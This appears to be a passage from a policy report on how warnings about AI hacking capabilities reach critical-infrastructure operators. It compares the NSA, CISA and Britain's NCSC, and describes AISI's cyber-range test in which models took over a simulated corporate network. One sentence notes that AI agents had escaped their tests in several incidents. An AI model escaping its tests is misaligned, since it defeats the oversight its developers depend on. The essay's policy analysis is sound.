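In October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology, is vice chair. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no sign of CISA on the task force.

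The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day window that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study covers cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as biosecurity and the control of AI models.

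On 12 November the task force discussed how to get operators to report AI-powered attacks, and flaws in their own systems, without fear of legal consequences. Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. This account, from an administration spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), mentions no decisions. By then, OpenAI and other developers had admitted, often weeks or months afterwards, to a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their tests.

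Operators' reports would strengthen the case for intelligence agencies controlling the channel. If a utility reports an odd intrusion, the NSA may be able to match it with something it has intercepted abroad, and then warn other utilities. The plan depends on the 2015 information-sharing act. A senior official told The Record in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. In mid-November Reuters reported that the law would expire in December.

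A few days after the meeting, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton that American defences "are not keeping pace" with AI. They asked him to bring together developers, operators and agencies, and to set a national challenge to shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting against it (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

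### When an agency would rather keep the flaw

The main objection to this view is that the NSA attacks as well as defends. Its director has long also commanded US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The NSA, like criminals, can use a flaw in a widely used product to break into systems, but it loses that access if it tells the manufacturer, which can then fix the flaw. The agency may therefore withhold what it learns. The United States and Britain each have a procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, known as an equities process because each part of government has a stake, or equity, in the outcome.

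The American version dates from 2010, and the White House published its current charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw unknown to the public must submit it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more to say whether they have an interest in it. A board from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA, then tries to agree on whether to disclose the flaw, and takes a majority vote if it can't. The members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it is for spying. If they decide to disclose it, the government aims to tell the manufacturer within seven business days. If they keep it secret, they reconsider the decision every year.

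Under the charter, agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can keep a flaw out of the process, and so can some sensitive operations. The charter also excludes badly configured systems, which attackers often exploit.

GCHQ published its own process in November 2018 and says its default is to disclose flaws. A technical panel considers each flaw first, and a board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, decides the cases the panel can't settle. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee above the board. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent watchdog, checks how GCHQ applies the rules. Flaws that a partner country has already considered and shared are exempt, so if the NSA gives one to GCHQ, the American decision stands.

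Both processes cover software flaws only. If an agency learns that an AI model can now find such flaws, neither process sets a deadline for deciding whether to tell anyone. The June order doesn't mention the equities process, but a new flaw that the NSA found during its 30 days with a covered model should still go to the board under the 2017 charter. The order leaves any limits on the NSA's use of the model to the framework, which is secret.

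### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known case of an agency keeping a flaw secret involves EternalBlue, an NSA program that exploited the way Windows computers share files. It let an intruder take over a machine across a network without a password or any mistake by the user. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that a former employee had compared it to "fishing with dynamite". Former officials said it had produced extremely valuable intelligence.

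The NSA then discovered that someone had stolen its tools and warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. On 12 May, hackers whom the US and British governments later identified as North Korean released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries within days, and slowed only after a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the program checked before running.

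The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, investigated WannaCry's effect on the health service in England. The attack disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts. It infected 37 of them and locked staff out of their devices. The other 44 had different problems, for example because they shut down their email as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The auditors estimated that the health service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and in five areas emergency patients had to travel further for treatment. The government later estimated the cost at £92 million.

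The NSA's defenders can fairly point out that Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days before the attack. The health service's technology agency had told trusts to install it, and every infected organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows. The NSA's private warning also worked as supporters of agency control say it should, since Microsoft had a fix before the attackers had the tool.

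But the NSA gave that warning years late, and only because of a theft. If it had told Microsoft in 2012, most computers would have received the fix in routine updates or been replaced by 2017, and the stolen program would have been much less useful. The public notice also left out the most important fact the NSA knew, that someone had stolen a working attack. A hospital manager who read Microsoft's bulletin in March therefore had no reason to install that update before the month's other critical ones.

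### How much the agencies disclose

Supporters of agency control usually reply that EternalBlue was an exception and that agencies disclose most of the flaws they find. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It said manufacturers had already fixed some of the rest and it had kept others secret for national security reasons.

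That figure leaves out timing. Reuters reported soon afterwards, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them. Even EternalBlue could count as a disclosure, because the NSA eventually told Microsoft about the flaw. The percentage also gives every flaw equal weight, although one flaw in every copy of Windows matters more than dozens in obscure products.

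Congress has since required annual reports. The first public figures show that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the equities process in the 2023 fiscal year. The board had considered ten of them in an earlier year, so the government had presumably kept about a quarter of the total for some time. The report doesn't include the number of flaws the government still held, so no one can calculate the disclosure rate from it. GCHQ has not published a comparable annual count. The figures are consistent with the claim that agencies disclose most flaws, but they don't confirm it or show how long operators went unprotected.

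AI may also weaken the case for keeping a flaw secret, because that case depends on nobody else finding the flaw. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders would find about 6% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. A Harvard team, using a different set of flaws, estimated that 15% to 20% would be rediscovered each year. Both studies predate models like Mythos. When several companies' models search the same widely used code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and a flaw that could have stayed secret for five years in 2012 may now be found within a few months.

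The number of flaws has also grown. The American board disclosed 39 in a year, while Anthropic alone had reported nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws by July 2026. An NSA with early access to every covered model could find them at a similar rate. A committee from ten agencies can't debate each one, so the government would have to disclose most of them automatically or let the NSA hold them until the committee decides.

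## The view that a civilian cyber agency should be the hub

CISA runs no hacking operations, so unlike the NSA it loses nothing when a manufacturer fixes a flaw. Former CISA officials, groups that represent infrastructure owners, and some academic specialists want the agency at the centre of the government's work with operators. Most of them are arguing about federal cyber policy in general. If their view were applied to capability warnings, AI companies would report to CISA, which would then tell operators what to do.

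### The case for it

An operator that reports a break-in to a regulator may be fined, which is why lawyers warned banks to be careful about reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. CISA has no power to fine most of the companies it advises. It used to regulate security at chemical plants, but Congress let the law authorizing this lapse in 2023. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, CISA officials saw themselves as the nation's risk adviser rather than its manager, and most of their work with industry was voluntary.

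CISA is about to become slightly more like a regulator. It is finishing a rule under a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, that will require operators to report cyberattacks and ransom payments. The agency would then learn of attacks that victims now keep to themselves, which should improve its warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September that CISA planned to publish the final rule that month, but the acting director, Nick Andersen, declined to give an update.

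CISA also publishes most of its advice, so a small utility can share a public alert with the outside firm that maintains its computers without anyone needing a security clearance.

The argument that CISA knows the operators rests on its role as lead federal agency for eight of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which CyberScoop noted in March 2026. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, objected to an arrangement in which the agency waits for "marching orders" from the White House. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA would normally tell policymakers how industry was responding to new threats. Jen Easterly, a former director, wants CISA to work with AI labs, software makers and operators to fix the most dangerous flaws before adversaries use them. Her proposal resembles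 the 2024 one, in which a government coordinator alerts CISA and operators end up with specific things to patch.

CISA still relies on the NSA for knowledge of what foreign hackers can already do. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that when CISA drew up a list of companies to approach in the autumn of 2026, it used five to six years of intelligence on what hostile states seemed to value. A civilian hub would therefore still depend on the intelligence agencies for part of each warning, but its supporters argue that CISA should decide what to tell operators.

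### How CISA reaches operators

CISA's basic product is a public notice, which anyone can receive by email. An alert briefly describes a current problem, while an advisory gives more technical detail, and CISA often writes it with the FBI, the NSA or foreign agencies. CISA also gives orders to civilian federal agencies, including one on which security updates to install first. It recommends the same rules to operators, but they don't have to follow them.

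Other bodies pass the notices on. In spring 2026 CISA and its partners published guidance on adopting AI agents, which are programs that act with little supervision. On 7 May Snow (2026) summarised it for members of WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, and added that the agents' autonomy and access to systems give attackers new ways in. A utility manager could read the summary in a minute and forward it freely, since Snow had marked it TLP:CLEAR.

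For work that can't be public, CISA has the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which Easterly set up in 2021. Security companies, cloud providers, AI developers and government agencies use it to share information and plan joint responses. During the Log4j emergency that December, its members compared what they were seeing while CISA kept a public list of affected products.

In 2024 the JCDC held two exercises on AI. Chris Sestito, chief executive of the security company HiddenLayer, praised one of them in CISA's announcement as a way to simulate attacks on AI systems in a controlled setting. CISA drew on the exercises for its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook lists what a company should report after an incident or after finding a flaw, including what happened, which AI system it affected and how the company noticed. CISA then analyses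 the report, coordinates any response and passes on what other partners can use. Participation is voluntary, and companies rely on the 2015 sharing act for legal protection.

The JCDC playbook suits a developer that has been hacked better than one whose own model has become good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that could find flaws in other companies' products, but no intrusion or flaw in its own product to report. CISA already had contacts with AI companies through the JCDC, but the playbook covered a different kind of notice.

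CISA's most direct contact with small operators is through advisers in its ten regions. They visit sites, assess security and explain the agency's free services, which include scanning an operator's internet-facing computers for known flaws. An adviser can turn a general warning into a short list of steps for a particular plant, which a public notice or a partnership made up mostly of large technology companies can't do.

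### The sector councils

For nearly two decades CISA and its predecessor also met industry through 16 sector coordinating councils, one for each critical infrastructure sector. Owners, operators and their trade associations organised these councils themselves. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) was the legal framework that let them meet officials in private. The Department of Homeland Security's *The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2015) describes CIPAC's purpose as bringing officials together with owners and operators from each sector, and its work included joint planning.

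CIPAC mattered because its meetings were exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. That act normally requires public notice, balanced membership and public records when outsiders meet regularly to give the government collective advice. The exemption let a group of power companies meet officials at short notice to discuss a weakness, without announcing the meeting.

The Department of Homeland Security renewed CIPAC's charter in November 2024, and Secretary Kristi Noem ended it in March 2025. The councils still existed but could no longer give the government collective advice without triggering the public-meeting rules. A former CISA official, writing in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, points out that the JCDC and similar centres at the Department of Energy and the NSA survived, but argues that none of them replaced the councils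 as a steady forum. Operators told CyberScoop that the charter's end had blindsided them.

The department took more than 15 months to announce a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), on 1 July 2026. Mythos appeared during the gap, so CISA could not consult sector councils about it in the usual way. In September the agency was still reviewing industry groups' applications, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

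ANCHOR-CI keeps sector councils and adds councils for regions, for industries that span sectors, and for problems that affect several sectors. The former official suggests AI threats as a subject for a cross-sector council. Such a council could include both AI developers and the power and water companies that their models might endanger, which was difficult under the old structure. Andersen cited the old information technology council as an example. It became the "everything council" because officials had encouraged so many kinds of company to join. Meetings will be closed, though AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, notes that CISA must post the agendas.

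CISA's director will approve the councils and their members. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, contrasts this with CIPAC, under which industry chose its own representatives. He wants a consistent process so that membership doesn't depend on an administration's favour. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who now directs a cross-sector infrastructure group, welcomes the wider membership but says self-government helped the councils respond quickly and keep their members' confidence. The founding notice also left out most of the rules on procedure, ethics and records.

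These criticisms matter to the case for CISA because operators are supposed to trust it partly for its lack of power over them. A company may be less candid with the agency that assigned its seat if it can lose that seat.

### The guide of 30 November 2026

CISA's most recent warning about AI drew on its own work with victims. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which CISA posted on 30 November with contributions from Canada's cyber agency, is a guide to software that uses AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

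CISA's main finding was that the tools let attackers hit more organisations, try more ways in and do both faster, while using the same methods and going after the same flaws as before. This is useful and slightly reassuring for operators, because the defences they already know about still work. CISA told them to take systems off the internet where they can, install the most important updates promptly, use login methods that resist phishing, limit what each account can do, and divide up their networks.

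Some of CISA's advice seems to draw on experience cleaning up after these attacks. The agency told defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. It also told operators to decide in advance who may take emergency measures, such as disconnecting a system, and to test those measures. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that Canadian officials had seen intruders gain privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after choosing a target. A utility that needs a board member's approval to shut down a system could easily lose that much time waiting for it.

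Operators have better reason to act on CISA's guide than on Anthropic's warning about Mythos, because the guide described attacks that had already happened to organisations like theirs, while the warning was a forecast by a company with a product to sell. But a hub that relied only on its own incident work would learn of attacks after they had happened, so its warnings would always come too late for some victims. It would still need the developers' forecasts to warn operators earlier.

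Microsoft had published its own account on 6 November, and the FBI had also issued a warning, before CISA's guide appeared. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts alongside CISA's. CISA mainly put the defensive steps in one place and linked to the other warnings for detail. The guide didn't give the number of incidents or break them down by sector, so a hospital manager couldn't tell from it whether attackers were mainly hitting hospitals. A CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

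The advice is also hard for small organisations to follow. CISA recommends collecting logs on a separate monitoring platform that trained staff watch, but few small water companies have the platform or the staff.

### What the agency has lost

The strongest objection to making CISA the hub is that it has lost so many staff. Axios reported in May 2026 that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. President Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more full-time posts, about a quarter of the remaining staff. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. It also got access to Mythos about two months after the NSA was reported to be using it.

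An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. Another described CISA's role in the Mythos response as "at the table, not in the game". The Treasury then got the job of running Gold Eagle, although finding dangerous flaws and warning people about them had been central to CISA's work.

CISA has also changed the kind of person it hires. Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, reported that the agency wants people with broad knowledge because its resources are limited. Andersen said he needed staff who could "pivot from day to day". Generalists can deliver most capability warnings, since the advice to patch faster and divide up networks is much the same for a bank as for a dam. They are less able to take the next step and work out whether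 a model that can take over an office network could also reach the pumps, because that requires knowledge of pumps.

CISA is also missing from the White House task force on AI. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the group could struggle in its work with operators as a result.

Andersen's priorities raise doubts about the claim that CISA reaches everyone. In November he said the agency had chosen about 100 companies for its first talks on strengthening their systems. A government working group listed the companies that matter most to the economy, public health and safety, and national defence. CISA compared that list with its intelligence on what adversaries seemed to want, and approached the companies that appeared in both. The talks cover how a company would run its systems in isolation and how it would recover.

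The plan is a sensible use of scarce staff, and it reaches beyond the hundred on the list. Andersen said that if a port is on the list, CISA also needs to talk to the port's energy and telecommunications providers. But a small water company will hear from CISA under this plan only if something important depends on it.

Axios noted that some experts questioned how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts. If they are right, reversing the cuts would not be enough.

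### Rebuilding it

CISA's defenders reply that the administration chose these losses and can undo them. The administration has begun rehiring. In May Andersen told staff that CISA would hire more than 300 people for essential roles, and in June the new Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, told lawmakers he wanted about 600. By September roughly 250 people had tentative offers and were waiting for a start date, and Andersen listed regional advisers among the priorities. CISA had about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 and lost about a third of them, or 1,100 people. Hiring 600 would replace a little over half of those, and CISA doesn't know when it will reach that number.

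The proposed $707 million cut was a request to Congress, which sets CISA's budget. The White House could add CISA to the task force at any time. It could also give CISA new models on the same day the NSA gets them, without needing more staff.

The trouble with this reply is that a decision reversed once can be reversed again. One source told Axios that when Trump hears "CISA" he thinks of Chris Krebs, the director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. An agency that depends on voluntary cooperation also needs staff whom operators have known for years, and hiring new people doesn't restore those relationships. CISA's leadership is unsettled too. One nominee for director withdrew earlier in the year, and Democrats called the next nominee "disqualified" after a confirmation hearing, so Andersen was still acting director in November.

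Supporters also say that no other body reaches small operators. This is slightly overstated, since the FBI has field offices, states run their own cyber centres, and WaterISAC serves utilities directly. But California's centre had to assemble its Mythos bulletin largely from Anthropic's own claims, and an ISAC's members are only the companies that chose to join. CISA can offer free help in every state and sector without requiring membership. The June order reflected this by giving CISA, rather than the Treasury or the NSA, the task of getting security tools to small operators.

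### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed making AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. This would bring AI developers into the system through which CISA deals with operators. The proposal, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, defines the sector to include the companies that develop and run AI systems, the models themselves, data centres and specialised chips.

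Their main concern is protecting AI companies from attack. They argue that so many services depend on a few models that one attack could disrupt several sectors. Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice because of its legal mission, its experience with eight other sectors and its work on problems that span sectors. A designated sector can get free help with incidents, security software and tailored intelligence on threats.

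The proposal would help with capability warnings mainly as a side effect. Anthropic or OpenAI would have a designated agency and regular meetings with its staff, so it would be clearer whom to call first. The designation wouldn't by itself oblige them to report anything. CISA would also be protecting companies whose claims it has to assess, although it already protects software makers while publicising their flaws.

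Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects agencies to fight over the lead role, because the whole government has to agree on who fills it and the Commerce and Treasury departments have been more prominent in AI policy. He also thinks ANCHOR-CI already covers part of the proposal, since CISA can now call meetings quickly and its director can add individual companies to existing sectors. Kolasky expects that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually count as critical infrastructure, but warns that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they work.

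Andersen, CISA's acting head, seems to favor a different approach. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he prefers to identify the particular systems whose failure would do the most harm rather than label whole industries as critical. In March he had also argued against sticking rigidly to the list of which agency leads which sector. The proposal would give CISA a bigger formal role, of a kind he considers less important than it used to be.

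### Vetting models or protecting operators

In the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, a former official who spent four years at CISA takes the argument further. The former official accepts that Mythos crossed a threshold and needed a response, but thinks the one under discussion in May, a mandatory pre-release review modelled on drug approval, targets the wrong "chokepoint", with direct consequences for operators.

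This view has considerable merit. A review covers one model at one moment, while a utility with an unpatched system is exposed to every model that can find the flaw, including foreign and open-weight models that no American review would stop. The November incidents also support the argument, since CISA found that attackers were still targeting the same vulnerabilities as before. The order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary, but its most detailed procedure was still for testing models, and it left the help for small operators vague.

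Delaying an AI model's release gives banks and software makers time to fix flaws before attackers find them, but it does little for a hospital with nobody to install the fixes. A government can both review models and help operators, though the two compete mainly for money and officials' attention.

In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) call for independent review of high-consequence systems before release and rapid reporting of serious incidents to government and the organisations affected. They work at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies threats to infrastructure. They care less about which body is in charge than about whether someone has the authority, resources and responsibility to act on a warning. CISA has the responsibility, but it can't order a private water company to patch its systems, and it is still hiring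 the advisers who might persuade one to do so.

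## The view that an intelligence service should warn through a public arm

CISA depends on the NSA for knowledge of foreign hackers, and the NSA has little contact with small operators. Britain avoided that split in 2016 by giving the job of advising the public to the NCSC, part of its signals intelligence service, GCHQ. NCSC staff can read secret reports, but they publish most of their advice. Supporters think a warning loses the least information when the people who read the secret reports also write the public version.

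Some of America's closest allies do the same. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members' cyber security agencies issued a joint alert, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, on 22 June 2026, and the signatures reflect how each country divides the work. For each of the other four countries, the only signatory was the head of a cyber centre inside a signals intelligence service. The United States had two signatories, one from CISA and one from the NSA.

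### The case for one organisation

George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the NCSC in a speech at GCHQ in November 2015. Several government bodies were advising companies on cybersecurity at the time, and Osborne wanted a single point of contact. He put the centre inside GCHQ because the best expertise was there and much of it had to stay secret. The centre opened in October 2016 with offices in central London, which company staff could visit more easily than GCHQ's fenced headquarters in Cheltenham.

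Warning through a public arm addresses the fear that public advice will expose a secret source, because an NCSC analyst who has read the secret report can check each sentence of the advice against it. In the United States, the NSA has to write a tearline, a version of the report cleared for wider release, and hand it to CISA, whose staff may not know what was left out.

The NCSC's assessment team bases its public forecasts on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, according to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of the threat up to 2028. Readers can't tell which parts of a forecast rest on secret evidence and which on public evidence. To make up for this, the NCSC uses a fixed scale of probability words that British intelligence analysts share. "Highly likely", for example, means roughly 80% to 90%.

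AISI does the testing. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no spying role, so a company can hand over an unreleased model without giving it to the part of government that breaks into networks. AISI also tests on simulated networks, so it can publish results without declassifying anything. The two bodies still work closely. Their joint post, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, is about using AI to harden systems, detect intruders and automate the response.

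### What AISI measured in November 2026

The warning of 1 December 2026 is the best example of the two bodies working together. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network that two OpenAI models broke into. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its security design.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network had separate Windows domains for offices, network managers and researchers. Administrators had a dedicated computer for their most powerful accounts, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and security software monitored each machine.

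Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details. AISI told it to take control of the research domain by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password, and gave it no hints. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
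|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attack of that length could be finished overnight. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

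Several limits of the test affect what an operator should conclude from it. The network's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder. A competent security team might notice something during a 15-hour attack. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards.

A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the computers that faced the outside world. The result is strong evidence about what a model can do once it is inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether it could have got in.

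AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that makes login secrets harder to steal, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The machines' updates were at least two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as they dated from before September. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Some of these conditions made the models' task easier, but the lack of old equipment probably made it harder, since attackers often get in that way.

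AISI pointed out that the models might do better with more money, better supporting software or human guidance, so it regards its findings as a minimum. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### What the NCSC concluded and advised

The NCSC responded the same day in a post by Peter Haigh. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. The most exposed were those that fell short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, or of the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard for essential services. The NCSC expected that defenders could detect such attacks, though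 detection only helps a company that responds in time.

AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. The NCSC concluded that open models would probably have comparable hacking ability during 2027. This may be the most useful sentence in the warning for an operator, because it sets a rough deadline for work that managers might otherwise postpone.

The NCSC's advice starts with systems that face the internet. Organisations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be there and put much of the rest behind a login system or a private network. For whatever remains, they should ask whether they know what is exposed, whether they maintain it quickly enough, and whether they can spot suspicious activity and isolate and recover the system. They should install updates "within hours (rather than days)". If an old system on the internet can't take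 updates, its owner should plan to remove it and meanwhile assume that an intruder may already be inside. The NCSC also told organisations to redo any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

If a model can take over a well-run network from the inside for $168, keeping it out matters more. The test therefore indirectly supports the NCSC's decision to put internet-facing systems first. But it provides little evidence that following the NCSC's priorities would have stopped the models, which partly bypassed those systems.

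The warning was fast by government standards, but it came after the model's release. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, a few days before OpenAI released it. Operators who relied on public advice learned AISI's result about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, so these operators already had the company's own assessment.

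### From the April letter to the December post

The NCSC had been warning about AI for almost three years by then. In January 2024 it expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks over the following two years, mainly by improving existing methods such as deceptive emails. In a 2025 assessment covering the period to 2027, it forecast that AI tools for breaking into networks would spread to more states and criminals. Neither forecast gave operators much reason to change their plans for a particular month.

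Claude Mythos Preview made the messages more urgent. On 15 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced the model, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to business leaders. In their letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained that serious attacks had depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do some of that work. They asked boards to use the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, get Cyber Essentials and sign up for the NCSC's free alerts. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, published his own letter in the *Financial Times*.

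The warning changed slightly as it was passed on. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about AISI's findings and described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting flaws. The trade body techUK had summarised the same research as finding "substantially" more capability. Ofcom also called Mythos a clear escalation, so operators would still have understood that the news was bad. But a manager weighing this against other spending could reasonably have concluded from "incrementally" that it could wait.

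The NCSC's next message, *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, was more practical. In it, chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a surge of software updates as AI exposed decades of neglected flaws. An operator can plan for that by budgeting for staff and agreeing in advance when it may shut systems down.

The Five Eyes alert in June was aimed at boards. The agencies wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", and recommended five actions:

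1. Reduce what is exposed.
2. Patch faster.
3. Deal with unsupported systems.
4. Tighten control over who can log in.
5. Rehearse for incidents.

They admitted that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". They also acknowledged that industrial systems often have long update cycles, but offered no way to shorten them.

Software makers then issued updates at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The article covers a post by Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, who argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. In its annual review in November, the NCSC said it believed the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" if they invest, because they control the systems under attack. The two positions are compatible if Chismon was describing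 the present and the review a possible future, but a finance director who read both might not know which to budget for.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covered the launch of that review on 3 November. Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The NCSC thought it highly likely that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure would use AI-powered malware by 2028, and expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. Martin noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws software makers were finding.

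The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, had a headline about Britain facing "AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline left out the assessment's probability and referred to attacks in general instead of one kind of ransomware attack. Journalists and busy executives are more likely to see the headline than the assessment.

The forecasts became more specific over this period. In 2024 the NCSC expected a general increase in attacks, and by December 2026 it was estimating when open models would catch up and which companies were most exposed. The advice changed much less. Patching in hours instead of days is a real change, and so is treating an old internet-facing system as already compromised, but most of the rest could have appeared in a notice from 2020.

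The lack of a rise in attacks doesn't prove the warnings were wrong. Attackers may need time to adopt new tools, software updates may have closed some flaws before anyone used them, and victims may not have noticed. At the end of November, CISA reported many incidents involving AI tools, though it gave no figure to compare with earlier years. But the Five Eyes agencies had said "months" in June, and some executives will remember that if nothing has happened to them by the summer of 2027.

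### Closer channels

A public post reaches everyone but can't tell a particular company what is wrong with its systems. The simplest NCSC service that can is Early Warning. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names for free, and the NCSC compares them with information, some of it not public, about infected machines, exposed weaknesses and suspicious traffic. The organisation gets an alert if something matches, so a small water company can benefit from restricted sources without any of its staff having a security clearance.

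More than 10,000 organisations had joined Early Warning by 2025. Britain has over five million businesses, most of them very small, so a better measure of the service's reach would be the share of infrastructure operators that use it. The service also sends threat indicators and vulnerability notices, and news that a model has improved gives it nothing to match.

Industry 100, which began in 2017, brings company staff into the NCSC part-time while their employers keep paying them. They get security clearances and work beside government analysts. Before advice goes out, an engineer from a power company can tell its NCSC author that "patch within hours" is impossible for a turbine controller. The scheme's weakness is that it favours banks and large technology companies, because an employer must be able to spare a skilled person. The Cyber League, a newer scheme, gathers industry experts to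 discuss threats with NCSC analysts and takes less of their time.

Sector information exchanges are older than the NCSC. In each one, a small group from one industry or technical field, such as finance, telecommunications or industrial control systems, meets officials in confidence. The same people come each time, because members talk more openly about their own break-ins to people they know. British officials devised the Traffic Light Protocol in the early 2000s for this kind of sharing. An exchange would be a natural place to discuss a model that AISI had tested but its developer had not yet released, provided the developer agreed. Companies outside the group would have to wait for the public version.

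The Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership was meant to reach more people. The government launched it in 2013 as an online platform where companies and officials could share information about attacks. The NCSC took it over in 2016 and later relaunched it as Connect Inform Share Protect. In December 2026 the menu on the NCSC's website listed Industry 100 and the Cyber League among its schemes for industry, but not this platform. The platform may still be open, but a company looking for a way to share information would find the smaller schemes first.

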